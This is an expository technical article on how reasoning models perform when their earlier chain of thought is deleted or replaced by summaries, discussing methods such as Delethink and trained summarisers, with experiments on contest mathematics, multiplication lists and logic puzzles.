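# Capability lost when reasoning models cannot see their own earlier steps

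## What a reasoning model can see, and how the loss is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of words, and the model can normally use all of it at every step. Some systems replace the older parts with a short extract or summary while the model is still working. They do this mostly to save memory and computing time, and sometimes because models perform worse as the text they have to process gets longer. It takes experiments to find out whether the deletion reduces the model's performance, and on which tasks.

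### Tokens, context and the cache

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe generation as a loop. The network takes the tokens so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system draws one of them, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again, so the model's output becomes part of its input. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) therefore treats chain of thought as a form of memory, because the model can track a changing state by writing it down.

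The context window, the maximum size of the context, is now a million tokens for most current Claude models. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs, compares the window to working memory and warns that accuracy and recall decline as it fills. By default, recent Claude models keep their earlier thinking in the window from one user message to the next. On older Opus and Sonnet models, and on Haiku models up to 4.5, Anthropic removes that thinking.

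The network reads its context through attention. In each attention layer, every token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

output_i = Σ_{j≤i} w_ij · v_j, with w_ij proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

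Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and d is the length of a key. Later tokens cannot alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so the system stores them for reuse in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token, while the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Markovian Thinker* that a million tokens of reasoning would fill the memory of an H100, a data-centre processor, even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

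In every layer above a model's lowest, a token's cached key and value depend on the text before it as well as on the token itself. The cached entries for a sentence can therefore carry some information from the preceding page even after that page is gone.

### One sum under four arrangements

Take the problem 23 × 47 + 16 × 35 + 52 × 18. A model might work through it like this:

1. 23 × 40 = 920
2. 23 × 7 = 161
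3. 920 + 161 = 1,081
4. 16 × 30 = 480
5. 16 × 5 = 80
6. 480 + 80 = 560
7. 52 × 10 = 520
8. 52 × 8 = 416
9. 520 + 416 = 936
10. 1,081 + 560 + 936 = 2,577

Suppose the system cuts the reasoning after line 9. (Real chunks, the stretches of reasoning between cuts, are hundreds or thousands of tokens long.) The arrangement determines what the model can see when it writes line 10.

| Arrangement | Text in view | Cache | Route to line 10 |
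|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Question and lines 1–9 | Original entries for all of it | Add the three results |
| Verbatim tail | Question and lines 7–9 | Rebuilt from the kept text | 936 is there; work out 1,081 and 560 again |
| Summary state with restart | Question and "first product 1,081; second 560; third 936" | Rebuilt from the kept text | Add the three results |
| Block masking | Question and the same summary | Summary entries computed while lines 1–9 were still in view | Add the three results, perhaps with traces of the hidden lines |

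A verbatim tail is the easiest to make, since nobody has to write it, and it is the core of Aghajohari and colleagues' method, Delethink. Its weakness is that it keeps whatever came last, useful or not. A summary state can keep line 3 however long ago the model wrote it, but only if someone chooses the right things to keep. If line 2 had wrongly read 151, the summary would give the first product as 1,071 without showing where the number came from.

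In a restart, the system empties the cache and the network rereads the kept text, so only the text carries over. In block masking, the system hides the old reasoning from attention but leaves the summary's cached entries unchanged. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses block masking and reports that its model does worse after a restart with exactly the same summary text, so the two methods need separate treatment.

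Working systems mix these types. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, put a summary before an exact copy of the last 128 tokens. Delethink also keeps about a hundred tokens from the start of the reasoning, because the model may have set out a plan there.

All of these systems delete the model's working but keep the original question, so in the example a model that has lost 1,081 can still read "23 × 47" and multiply again. Agents that use tools also have outside information in their history, such as search results and error messages, and the question may not help them recover it.

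### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of the loss is a subtraction:

gap = accuracy with full context − accuracy with a bounded written state

The gap is measured in percentage points. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ConCise*, study systems that answer questions over several rounds of document search, and look for a compressed input that keeps the same difference below a chosen tolerance. The gap can be negative. Cao and Xie ran a four-billion-parameter model on 90 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. It solved 53.4% with its full reasoning in view and 61.1% when it continued from summaries written by a trained summariser, a gap of −7.7 points.

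Such a number means little without knowing what else differed between the two runs, and differences in training mislead most easily. Kontonis and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to summarise its reasoning in blocks and continue from the summaries. It scored 45.1% on a collection of eleven mathematics contests, 9.2 points below the original model's 54.3%. But a control copy trained on the same reasoning texts without the summaries scored only 49.2%. The gap from the control is 4.1 points, so more than half of the apparent loss came from the extra training rather than from hidden text. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the summarising version of Olmo-3-7B scored 1.3 points below the original model but 3.8 points above its control. Each score has an error of about 2.5 points, and neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

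One clean way to measure the loss is to run the same model with and without access to its earlier steps, which shows how much capability a model loses when it has never practised working under deletion. Another is to give two copies equivalent training, one with its earlier steps visible and one with them deleted, and measure the loss that remains after practice. There is no reason to expect the two results to agree. Cao and Xie's design is close to the first method, since the same model solves the problems throughout, but the summariser is a second network that could in principle do a little of the problem-solving itself.

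Models tend to solve more problems when they can think for longer, so a fair comparison gives both arrangements the same total number of tokens, summed over all chunks. For the AIME result above, the total was 32,000 tokens, and Cao and Xie counted only what the solver wrote, not the summaries. Methods with the same limit can still use different amounts of it. One method in their comparison, Reasoning Cache, starts a new attempt after each answer until it reaches the limit, whereas the others stop at the first answer. With 128,000 tokens, it scored 52.2% on their mathematics problems. When they stopped it after the first attempt that ended by itself, it scored 42.9%.

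Chance also affects the measured loss, because models sample their tokens at random and contests have few problems. On a set of 30, each problem is worth 3.3 points. Cao and Xie averaged 32 runs per problem and still report standard errors of 5 to 8 points on a 30-problem contest, since more runs cannot make up for having few problems. Comparing the two arrangements problem by problem reduces the error considerably, because a problem that is hard under one is usually hard under the other. On the AIME set, each score has a standard error of 4.1 points, but the difference between the scores has a standard error of only 1.4 points.

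All these figures are averages over single attempts, which the literature calls pass@1. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and it can differ greatly from the average. A problem that a model gets right one time in twenty adds almost nothing to its average, yet 64 attempts will include a success about 96% of the time. On the 2026 AIME, the summarising Qwen3-8B's average was 9.5 points below the original model's, but its coverage over 64 attempts was 3.3 points higher, a difference of one problem. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the model has become less consistent but has not lost the underlying ability. That seems right, but a user who takes the first answer is still more likely to get a wrong one.

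### Why less information need not mean lower accuracy

It is tempting to think that a gap must be positive, since a model with less to read can hardly know more. There is a theorem that seems to confirm it. Let H be the complete history of reasoning, S the state that a system computes from it, and A the right answer. The mutual information I(X;A) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about A. If S comes from H alone, with no separate access to the answer, then

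I(S;A) ≤ I(H;A)

This is the data-processing inequality. Rewriting a text cannot add information about something outside it. Yan and colleagues apply the inequality to compressed histories. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies it to the messages that cooperating models send one another, and derives a result about error rates. A reader with the full history H can write the same summary S, ignore the rest, and do exactly what a reader given only S would do. The best achievable error rate with H is therefore never higher than with S.

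But this bound applies to the best possible reader, and a trained network is some way short of that. Tran and Kiela therefore distinguish the full context from the effective context, which is the part the model manages to use. The theorem ranks the summary below the full context but doesn't show that it ranks below the effective context. According to *PACE* (2026), the argument holds only if the token budget is fixed and the model's reasoning does not degrade over long contexts.

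The inequality matters even less for a self-contained mathematics problem, because the question already determines the answer. Any state that includes the question contains as much information about A, in the theorem's sense, as the complete history does, so the two sides are equal. Deletion removes finished computation. Shannon's measure of information does not count this loss because, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) states among its premises, it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same Shannon information, but a reader who cannot break the code can use only the plain text. They define a measure of information relative to what a limited reader can do with it, and under that measure processing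 can create information. A good summary may create usable information in the same way.

Much evidence shows that models use long contexts badly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between the material of a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. The models tested are now old, and the effect was uneven (blank padding raised a Gemini model's score on school arithmetic by 6 to 9 points). But in *Reasoning Shift* (2026), four newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking, also lost between 9% and 15% on olympiad problems when the context held other material, and they reasoned more briefly. Filler is a poor substitute for a model's own working, and *RecaLLM* (2026) comes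 closer to that case. Its models looked up an entry in their context less reliably when they first had to solve a mathematics problem to find out which entry to look for, even though they still solved the problem.

The other reason for caution is that a model can rebuild what it has lost. In an example in *Free()* (2026), another model wrongly deleted key steps from a geometry solution, and the reasoning model wrote the same steps again. Rebuilding takes tokens and does not always succeed. In one experiment in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all earlier reasoning partway through an office task raised the reasoning that followed from 1,817 to 7,491 tokens, and the score still fell from 0.87 to 0.81. Such a loss shows up as wrong or missing answers when the token budget is tight, but may show up only as delay when the budget is generous.

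### Four abilities that draw on the past

How much a model has to rebuild depends on what it was using its earlier text for. *Trace as State* (2026) lists the current target, references the model has already resolved, and the frontier of a search (the options still open) among the useful contents of a reasoning trace. Four abilities rely on such records in different ways. Long-range recall requires one item from far back, such as the coordinate convention a model fixed at the start of a box-pushing puzzle. Backtracking requires a list of the branches that have already failed and the position at the last fork. Re-checking requires the derivation as well as the result, since the number 1,071 alone does not show that line 2 was wrong. Holding a large structure, such as a half-filled crossword, requires the whole current object at once. If that object is longer than the permitted state, even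 a perfect summariser cannot fit it in.

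## Competition mathematics with only the latest stretch of text kept

The solver of a school contest problem seldom needs to keep more than a few intermediate results, and can usually restate them in a line or two. This makes contest mathematics a favourable test for the crudest written state, the verbatim tail, which is the latest stretch of text kept word for word. Delethink, which Aghajohari and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, uses such a tail. They trained a small model while the system repeatedly deleted its older reasoning, and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained with all its reasoning visible.

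### How Delethink works

Delethink has two main settings. C is the largest amount of reasoning the model may have in view, and m is the length of the tail. In the main experiment C is 8,192 tokens and m is half of that. A solution then goes like this:

1. The model reads the question and writes up to C tokens. If it finishes within them, the run is no different from ordinary reasoning.
2. If it has not finished, the system attaches the first hundred tokens of this chunk to the question, where they stay for good.
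3. The system empties the cache and builds a new prompt from the question, those hundred tokens and the last m tokens of the chunk.
4. The model reads the new prompt and writes up to C − m more tokens.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model finishes or reaches a fixed number of chunks, I.

The model can write at most C + (I − 1)(C − m) tokens. With five chunks, that is 8,192 + 4 × 4,096 = 24,576 tokens (24K).

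| Chunk | Tokens the model writes | Earlier reasoning in view (besides the first hundred tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8,192 | None |
| 2 | 8,193–12,288 | 4,097–8,192 |
| 3 | 12,289–16,384 | 8,193–12,288 |
| 4 | 16,385–20,480 | 12,289–16,384 |
| 5 | 20,481–24,576 | 16,385–20,480 |

A result stays in context for 4,096 to 8,192 tokens after the model writes it, depending on where in the chunk it falls. To keep it longer, the model has to write it again.

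This method is a restart in the strict sense. Aghajohari and colleagues contrast it with sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Sliding-window attention never empties the cache, so the entries for newer tokens can still carry information from older text.

Delethink reduces the computation needed for long solutions. With full context, reasoning S times as long takes about S² times as much attention computation. With Delethink it takes only S times as much, because the model processes S times as many chunks of the same size. Delethink does process most tokens twice, once when writing them and again when rereading the tail of the previous chunk, so it needs slightly more arithmetic than full context below about 30,000 tokens. At a million tokens it needs a seventeenth as much. Its smaller cache saves time even at 24,000 tokens, where a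 training step took 215 seconds instead of 248.5. For solutions averaging around 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months on a single H100 with Delethink and 27 months with full context.

### Training at equal budgets

The training method is reinforcement learning: the model attempts problems, and the training program makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. For each problem the model writes eight complete solutions. A solution earns a reward R of 1 if it reaches the right answer within the budget, and 0 otherwise. The program then computes

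advantage = (R − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so a right solution gets +1.7 and a wrong one −0.6. Every token in every chunk of a solution gets the same number.

If the model restates its key equation just before the first cut and finds the answer in chunk 5, the restatement gets credit, but so does every useless sentence in the same solution. Only averaging over many attempts can separate the two. Nobody tells the model what to put in the tail. Amirhossein Kazemnejad, one of Delethink's designers, explains in VentureBeat's *New Markovian thinking technique unlocks a path to million token AI* that training forces the model to learn to carry forward whatever the task depends on.

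Aghajohari and colleagues started with R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1. They trained it on DeepScaleR, which contains about 40,000 contest problems, for 1,000 steps of 128 problems each. The full-context version used the same problems, number of steps and 24K limit. They tuned the training settings on the full-context version and reused them for Delethink, which if anything favours the full-context version.

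The Delethink model scored 31% on AIME 2025 and its twin scored 29%, according to *More Affordable Reasoning*, a news article about the work. Delethink also scored higher on AIME 2024 and HMMT 2025. It matched or slightly outscored its twin on GPQA-Diamond and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

A gap of −2 points on AIME 2025 is less than one problem out of 30. Aghajohari and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem, which keeps the sampling error below 0.4 points, so the difference between these two trained models is probably real. But a second pair, trained from different random seeds, could easily differ by as much in the other direction. The AIME 2024 result is even weaker evidence, because they used that contest to pick the best version of each model. It seems fairest to call the gap zero. Aghajohari and colleagues wrote in the preprint that Delethink matches or surpasses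 full context, but in the later conference abstract they wrote that it reaches the same performance.

The two tests outside mathematics provide little evidence about this loss because the model was weak at both to begin with. Before training, it scored 34% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25%, and 19% on LiveCodeBench, so its scores didn't have far to fall when it lost access to its earlier steps.

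A third model, trained with full context but limited to 8K tokens in total, scored 5.5 points below Delethink. Both have at most the same amount of reasoning in view, but the 8K model has to stop where Delethink would start its second chunk, so the later chunks clearly help. Delethink may be using them to continue its earlier work from the tail, or partly to make fresh attempts at the question, which is always in view. Extra attempts would also raise the score. A version that kept only the question after each cut would distinguish these explanations, but the shortest tail in the experiments was about 1,000 tokens.

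Many solutions also finish within 8,192 tokens, before any text is deleted. The two arrangements are identical for these solutions, which pulls the measured gap towards zero. The lengths of the correct solutions partly address this concern. Delethink produced more correct solutions than its twin in the range of about 17,000 to 23,000 tokens, where every solution had gone through at least three deletions.

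### The same model without training

Before any training to work without its earlier text, R1-Distill 1.5B scored about the same with 8K chunks as with full context, given equal budgets. Two much larger open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, also came close to their full-context scores with 16K chunks.

When the untrained models could write for longer, Delethink pulled ahead. These are the preprint's scores for three sizes of R1-Distill, with full context first, Delethink second and the gap in brackets:

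| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.3 / 37.2 (−7.9) | 23.6 / 29.5 (−5.9) | 33.9 / 34.6 (−0.7) | 19.2 / 19.9 (−0.7) |
| 7B | 54.4 / 64.1 (−9.7) | 40.5 / 47.1 (−6.6) | 50.7 / 50.2 (+0.5) | 37.9 / 39.7 (−1.8) |
| 14B | 68.9 / 71.8 (−2.9) | 52.8 / 52.5 (+0.3) | 55.6 / 57.5 (−1.9) | 51.5 / 52.2 (−0.7) |

The large negative gaps do not mean that deletion improves reasoning for the same number of tokens. The full-context runs were limited to 32,000 tokens, the longest that DeepSeek recommends for these models, while Aghajohari and colleagues attribute Delethink's gain on AIME 2024 to reasoning of up to 128,000 tokens. The small differences are also uncertain. In the conference version, the 14B model's full-context score on GPQA-Diamond is 59.1%, which changes the gap from −1.9 to +1.6.

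The full-context model rarely uses extra tokens, because it finishes or stalls first. Aghajohari and colleagues tried to make it continue by cutting off its final answer and adding "Wait", but this lowered the 1.5B model's AIME 2024 score from 29.3% to 24.6%. In one geometry problem, the model found the right answer, 113, in 9,287 tokens. After several such interventions, it reopened questions it had already settled, ran into a conflict between two ways of computing a length, and ended with 15. Extra tokens are therefore not enough by themselves. However, adding "Wait" is a crude way to extend reasoning, since it makes a model reconsider an answer it has already given, whereas Delethink intervenes only while the model is still working.

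### Reasoning past the training budget

The trained models show the same split. When Aghajohari and colleagues raised the limit from 24K to 128K tokens, enough for 31 chunks, Delethink's score on AIME 2025 rose from 31% to 35%, while its twin's rose from 29% to 30%. Some of the problems took as many as 140,000 tokens to solve.

In a further test, Aghajohari and colleagues ran the full-context twin, which had not been trained with deletion, in 8K chunks. Its AIME 2025 score rose by nearly 4 points, almost as much as it had gained from its entire training. That accounts for most of Delethink's five-point lead at 128K and leaves a difference of one or two points, about the same as at 24K. This suggests a more ordinary explanation for the lead than that a model reasons better over long distances when it cannot see its past.

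They guess that the twin has learned roughly where its budget ends. It never earned a reward for anything it wrote after token 24,576, so it tends to stop before then. With 8K chunks, every restart puts the text back near the beginning of the context, so the network gets no sign that the end is close. They call this an illusion of infinite budget. The gain shrank when they used 16K chunks, which fits the guess. If they are right, the reversed gap comes mostly from when a model stops, and a full-context model trained with a larger budget might well keep improving too.

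The team extended Delethink by keeping C at 8K and raising the number of chunks from 5 to 23, which allows 96K tokens. They then trained the 24K model for another 150 steps on OpenMath, a collection of harder problems. The model reached 49% on AIME 2024, matching or beating the earlier model running with a 128K limit. Its solutions averaged 36,000 tokens, so a solution of average length was cut seven times. The run shows that a small model can continue a line of work, or at least keep making useful attempts, through many restarts. It doesn't measure how much capability is lost, because the team lacked the computing resources to train a full-context model for comparison.

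### Smaller chunks and shorter tails

The tail in the main experiment is fairly long, at 4,096 tokens, which Aghajohari and colleagues estimate is about ten textbook pages. They also trained versions with C at 4K and 2K, again with half of C as the tail and 24K tokens in total. A full-length solution is then cut 10 times in the 4K version and 22 times in the 2K version, compared with 4 times in the 8K version. The 4K version did slightly worse than the 8K one. The 2K version started much lower and stayed behind throughout, although it rose above the untrained model.

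That climb suggests that the model learned to write better tails, but it may also have learned to finish within the budget. Without training, R1-Distill models with 2K chunks almost never reached an answer within the budget, and their solutions were much longer than with larger chunks. Aghajohari and colleagues attribute this to the constant restarts, which keep returning the model to a point where it would normally go on writing. Training penalizes solutions that exceed the budget, and in the main run the failed, overlong solutions got shorter. Similar shortening probably explains some of the improvement at 2K.

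The best chunk size varied among the untrained models. For the 1.5B model, 4K chunks beat 8K chunks on both AIME contests and on LiveCodeBench once the budget was large, perhaps because the model stopped less often with 4K chunks. For the 7B and 14B models, 8K chunks were usually best or tied for best.

In another set of runs, Aghajohari and colleagues kept C at 8K and varied the tail from about 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, adjusting the number of chunks to keep the total near 44,000. The R1-Distill models' accuracy hardly changed on any of the four tests. The researchers conclude that these models need only a modest memory.

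But the tail is also 1,000 tokens in the 2K runs, where the same untrained models did badly. The difference is how often the text is cut. With full context, the 1.5B model's solutions to AIME 2024 problems average about 17,000 tokens. With a 1K tail, a solution of that length is cut twice if C is 8K and 15 times if C is 2K. A short tail seems harmless when the model has about 7,000 tokens to recover and make progress before the next cut, but very harmful when it has only 1,000. The 4K runs fall in between, as expected. In those runs, a longer tail helped the 7B model on most tests and the 1.5B model on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

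Any measured gap depends on the lengths of the tail, the chunk and the solution. The tail that was long enough for R1-Distill at 8K was too short for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which writes longer solutions and did clearly better on AIME and LiveCodeBench with a longer tail.

### Why deletion costs so little here

Aghajohari and colleagues offer some explanations, which they call speculative. One is that language models may reason better in a short context because developers train them mostly on short texts before teaching them to reason. *More Affordable Reasoning* adds the example of Llama 3, which Meta first trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. This explanation would fit the wider evidence that models use long contexts badly. But if it were the main reason, the untrained model should have done better with shorter contexts at equal budgets, and with 8K chunks it only did equally well. Delethink's small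 lead at 24K appeared during training.

Their other main suggestion is that people restate what they need as they write. Someone working through a long proof repeats the current equation before using it, and a model trained on such writing does the same, even with no sign that earlier text will be deleted. I find nothing in the accuracy figures that rules this out, and the untrained results are what I would expect if it were true.

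The conference version includes a solution in which the trained model gets stuck on a vector problem, copies the given equation again and expands it.

Another printed solution shows how the habit can fail. The question asks for the longest interval that contains more multiples of 2021 than of 2000. The model uses A for the number of multiples of 2021 and B for the number of multiples of 2000. Later it swaps the letters, finds that A is 2 and B is 1, and accepts an interval with two multiples of 2000 and only one of 2021. Small models also mix up labels when they can see all their earlier text, so deletion may not be the cause. But keeping only the latest text does remove a convention that the model set early and never restated.

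Restating works when the information worth keeping is short, as it usually is in contest problems. The question stays in view, the answer is a single number or expression, and the model can often derive a lost result again in a few lines. Large crosswords lack these advantages, and models that use Delethink without being trained for it fall behind on them.

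## Remembering what has been done: long lists and logic puzzles

A model that loses an intermediate result in a contest problem can usually recompute it from the question. On a long list of small tasks, it also needs a record of how far it has got, which the question does not contain. Cao and Xie built a test that requires such a record, using arithmetic that a small model mostly gets right.

### Sixty-four multiplications

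Cao and Xie gave R1-Distill 1.5B lists of 64 multiplications of a three-digit by a two-digit number, such as 730 × 74. The prompt told the model to solve them in order and write each answer on its own line. The problems were independent of each other. Cao and Xie made 24 lists and ran the model 16 times on each, with a limit of 49,152 tokens per run. They scored the first answer to each problem and counted a missing answer as wrong.

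In one arrangement, the model can see everything it has written. In the others, the system cuts the reasoning every 2,048 tokens and restarts the model from the question and a written state of at most 256 tokens.

| What the model sees of its earlier work | Correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (full context) | 46.9% | – |
| Last 256 tokens | 74.0% | −27.1 |
| First 100 and last 156 tokens, as in Delethink | 70.7% | −23.8 |
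| Untrained summary and last 128 tokens | 72.9% | −26.0 |
| Trained summary and last 128 tokens | 82.2% | −35.3 |
| Progress note and last 128 tokens | 87.5% | −40.6 |

A simple program writes the progress note. At one cut the note began "Done with Problems 1 to 12", listed the latest answers and ended with the text of Problem 13.

The model does worst with full context. Its accuracy falls steadily through the list and ends below 5%, while no other arrangement drops below 60% on any group of eight problems. The late problems are no harder than the early ones, so the decline must come from keeping finished work in view. Within the first 16,384 tokens of full-context reasoning, the model answered only 53% of Problems 57 to 63, and 7% of those answers were right. It had typically written about 11,000 tokens by then, a small part of what its context window can hold.

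Good records do not help much if the context still grows long. Cao and Xie gave Reasoning Cache, the method that makes repeated attempts, a perfect list of the model's own earlier answers and eight attempts of 16,384 tokens each. At the end, 28% of its latest answers to Problems 57 to 63 were right. The trained summaries reached 80% with less than half the tokens. In the eighth attempt of one printed run, the model started again from Problem 1 even though all 64 answers were in its context. By Problem 41 it was computing 220 × 70 instead of 838 × 64. It multiplied the wrong pair correctly, so its mistake was in reading the question.

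### Losing the place

The five shortened contexts are about equally long, so the spread in their scores, from 70.7% to 87.5%, comes from the content of the written state. The copied tail does fairly well, probably because the model uses about 180 tokens per problem, so its 256 tokens usually include the current problem's number. The Delethink-style state has only 156 recent tokens, fewer than the model uses on a typical problem.

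In one run, the first cut fell in the middle of Problem 13, 667 × 34. The untrained summary included that multiplication but didn't mention the list. The model finished the multiplication, gave 22,678 as its final answer and stopped after 3,050 tokens, leaving 51 problems unattempted. The trained summary from the same cut recorded that Problems 1 to 12 were done, and the model then got 63 of the 64 problems right.

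Both summarisers had the same instruction to begin with a few words on how far the work had got. Training raised the share of summaries that followed this instruction from 51.8% to 90.0%, and the share that gave the right position from 46.4% to 84.0%. Either summariser was therefore right about nine times in ten when it stated a position, and training mostly made it state one more often. The share of runs that ended like the one above, with the current product as the final answer, was 8.6% with untrained summaries and 1.0% with trained ones. However, the summariser was trained on this task, so its score doesn't show that it would track progress on an unfamiliar kind of list.

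*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured a different model's ability to keep its place in a list separately from its ability to process each item. Qwen3-8B received 400 records, one per message. For each, it had to add two numbers, copy a code and write a running count of the records so far. Without added text, the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. When a block of irrelevant text came before each record, the count failed in all 20 runs, but errors in the additions and codes did not clearly increase. Prompt length is unlikely to explain the failures, because each block disappeared from the history after its step, and the prompt at step 100 was only 14% longer than it would have been without the blocks.

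Serval also tested adding a reminder of the correct count before every message. With the irrelevant blocks still in place, no run had a counting error, compared with 15 of 20 without the reminder. In another test, Serval added 10 to a single count in the model's history. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs and never corrected it. A summary that states the wrong position could cause similar errors, especially once the text that would reveal the mistake is gone.

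### Training a summariser without right answers

Cao and Xie call their procedure TruSuCo (truncate, summarize, continue) and their training signal Delta-KL. A good summary, on their view, should leave the solver's next-token predictions as the full history would have left them. They apply this test only to short histories, where the solver still works well. The solver's own behaviour can then serve as the standard, and nobody has to supply right answers or summaries from a stronger model. For mathematics and puzzles, the training goes like this:

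1. The solver works on a question Q until it has written 4,096 tokens, called a.
2. With all of that in view, it writes eight continuations of up to 1,024 tokens each.
3. The summariser reads everything in a except the last 128 tokens and writes a summary. The summary and those 128 tokens form the state s.
4. The solver computes the probability of every token in the continuations twice, once after a and once after s.

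For the i-th token of a continuation, y_i, the difference is

Δ_i(s) = log p(y_i | Q, s, y_<i) − log p(y_i | Q, a, y_<i)

where y_<i stands for the earlier tokens of the same continuation. Δ is zero if the token is as likely after the summary as after the full history, and negative if it is less likely. Averaged over many continuations, Δ estimates the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

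Cao and Xie found that maximising the plain average Δ strongly favours copying the end of the text, probably because most tokens in a continuation finish the current sentence or calculation, and the exact recent wording predicts those best. Suppose a continuation has 100 tokens, of which 99 are routine and one is a coordinate that the solver fixed 3,000 tokens earlier. A copied tail predicts the routine tokens as well as the full history does. It gives the coordinate a probability of 0.1 where the full history gives 0.8, so Δ is ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.08 for that token and the average is −0.021. A summary that mentions the coordinate gives it a probability of 0.4, for a Δ of −0.69, but loses 0.05 on each routine token because its wording differs. Its average is −0.056, which is lower than the copied tail's.

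Delta-KL therefore gives each token a weight according to how badly a copied tail predicts it:

w_i = max(0, −Δ_i(tail))

R(s) = Σ w_i · min(Δ_i(s), 0) / Σ w_i

The tail is the last 640 tokens, which is the length of a full-length summary plus its 128 copied tokens. In the example, only the coordinate has weight, so the summary scores −0.69 and the tail −2.08. The "min" stops gains on some tokens from cancelling losses on others. The training program averages R over the continuations, subtracts a penalty if the summary hits its length limit, and makes the better summaries among eight candidates more likely.

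The training signal gives no credit for keeping a fact that the solver will not use within the next 1,024 tokens, however important the fact becomes later. The results at larger budgets therefore test whether the habit of keeping useful facts extends beyond the training conditions.

### Three puzzles and contest mathematics

For the main experiments, Cao and Xie used Reasoning Gym, a library that generates puzzles and checks the answers. In Zebra, the model uses clues to work out who lives in which of seven houses. In Sokoban, it plans moves that push boxes onto goals in a small grid. In Futoshiki, it fills in a number grid in which no row or column may repeat a number and signs between some neighbouring cells show which number is greater. The solver was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with a summary of up to 512 tokens after about every 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 32K solver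 tokens, with gaps calculated from unrounded scores.

| Task | Full context | Delethink | Untrained summaries | Trained summaries | Gap with trained summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 48.1 | 52.2 | 51.5 | 54.6 | −6.6 |
| Sokoban | 37.5 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 | −4.1 |
| Futoshiki | 45.2 | 45.9 | 34.2 | 46.1 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, 4B solver | 40.4 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 46.5 | −6.1 |
| Mathematics, R1-Distill 1.5B | 16.1 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 19.0 | −2.9 |

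With untrained summaries, the gap is +3.5 points on Sokoban and +11.0 on Futoshiki. Better summaries remove both losses with the same solver and the same amount of text deleted. The Futoshiki result is only a tie, since the standard error of the difference is 0.9 points.

The printed examples suggest why these two puzzles are so sensitive. In a Sokoban run, the untrained summary repeated the latest moves until it hit its length limit and never described the board, and the solver used its whole 64K-token budget and got the puzzle wrong. The trained summary gave the coordinate system, goals, boxes and plan, and the solver finished in 19,098 tokens. In a Futoshiki run, the untrained summary copied a chain of deductions, while the trained one listed the completed rows and remaining candidates. Cao and Xie chose these examples from problems where training helped a lot, so they don't show how common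 the difference is.

Delethink's loss on Sokoban has a similar cause. The kept tail was 4,096 tokens long, but in the runs Cao and Xie inspected, it often lacked the coordinate system and the goal positions. The board was still in the question, so the solver could have read the goals again, but it rarely recovered them.

### What the summaries keep

For each task, Cao and Xie used fixed programs to extract facts such as numbers, moves and filled cells from 512 stretches of reasoning. They then checked which of these facts appeared in the summaries.

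| Task | Facts kept: untrained | Facts kept: trained | Unsupported items: untrained | Unsupported items: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 23% | 38% | 20.7% | 6.7% |
| Sokoban | 53% | 59% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Futoshiki | 33% | 57% | 12.3% | 2.4% |
| Mathematics, 4B solver | 22% | 27% | 29.5% | 6.8% |
| Mathematics, R1-Distill 1.5B | 23% | 24% | 31.6% | 15.5% |

An item in a summary is unsupported if the reasoning lacks or contradicts it. The trained mathematics summaries omit about three quarters of the extracted facts, yet the solver does better with these summaries than with all the facts. Many of the omitted facts must be unnecessary or easy to rebuild. Futoshiki had the largest rise in facts kept and the largest accuracy gain from training, 12.0 points. But Sokoban gained 7.6 points with only a small rise in facts kept, so the number of facts kept doesn't fully measure a summary's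 value.

An unsupported item in a summary can do more damage than an omission. In a geometry problem about a trapezoid, the solver had found three of four circle centres when the system cut the text. The untrained summary added a fourth centre identical to the third. The solver used it and got the wrong area after 22,410 tokens. The trained summary recorded that the last centre was unfinished, and the solver reached the right answer, 9√15, in 8,064 tokens.

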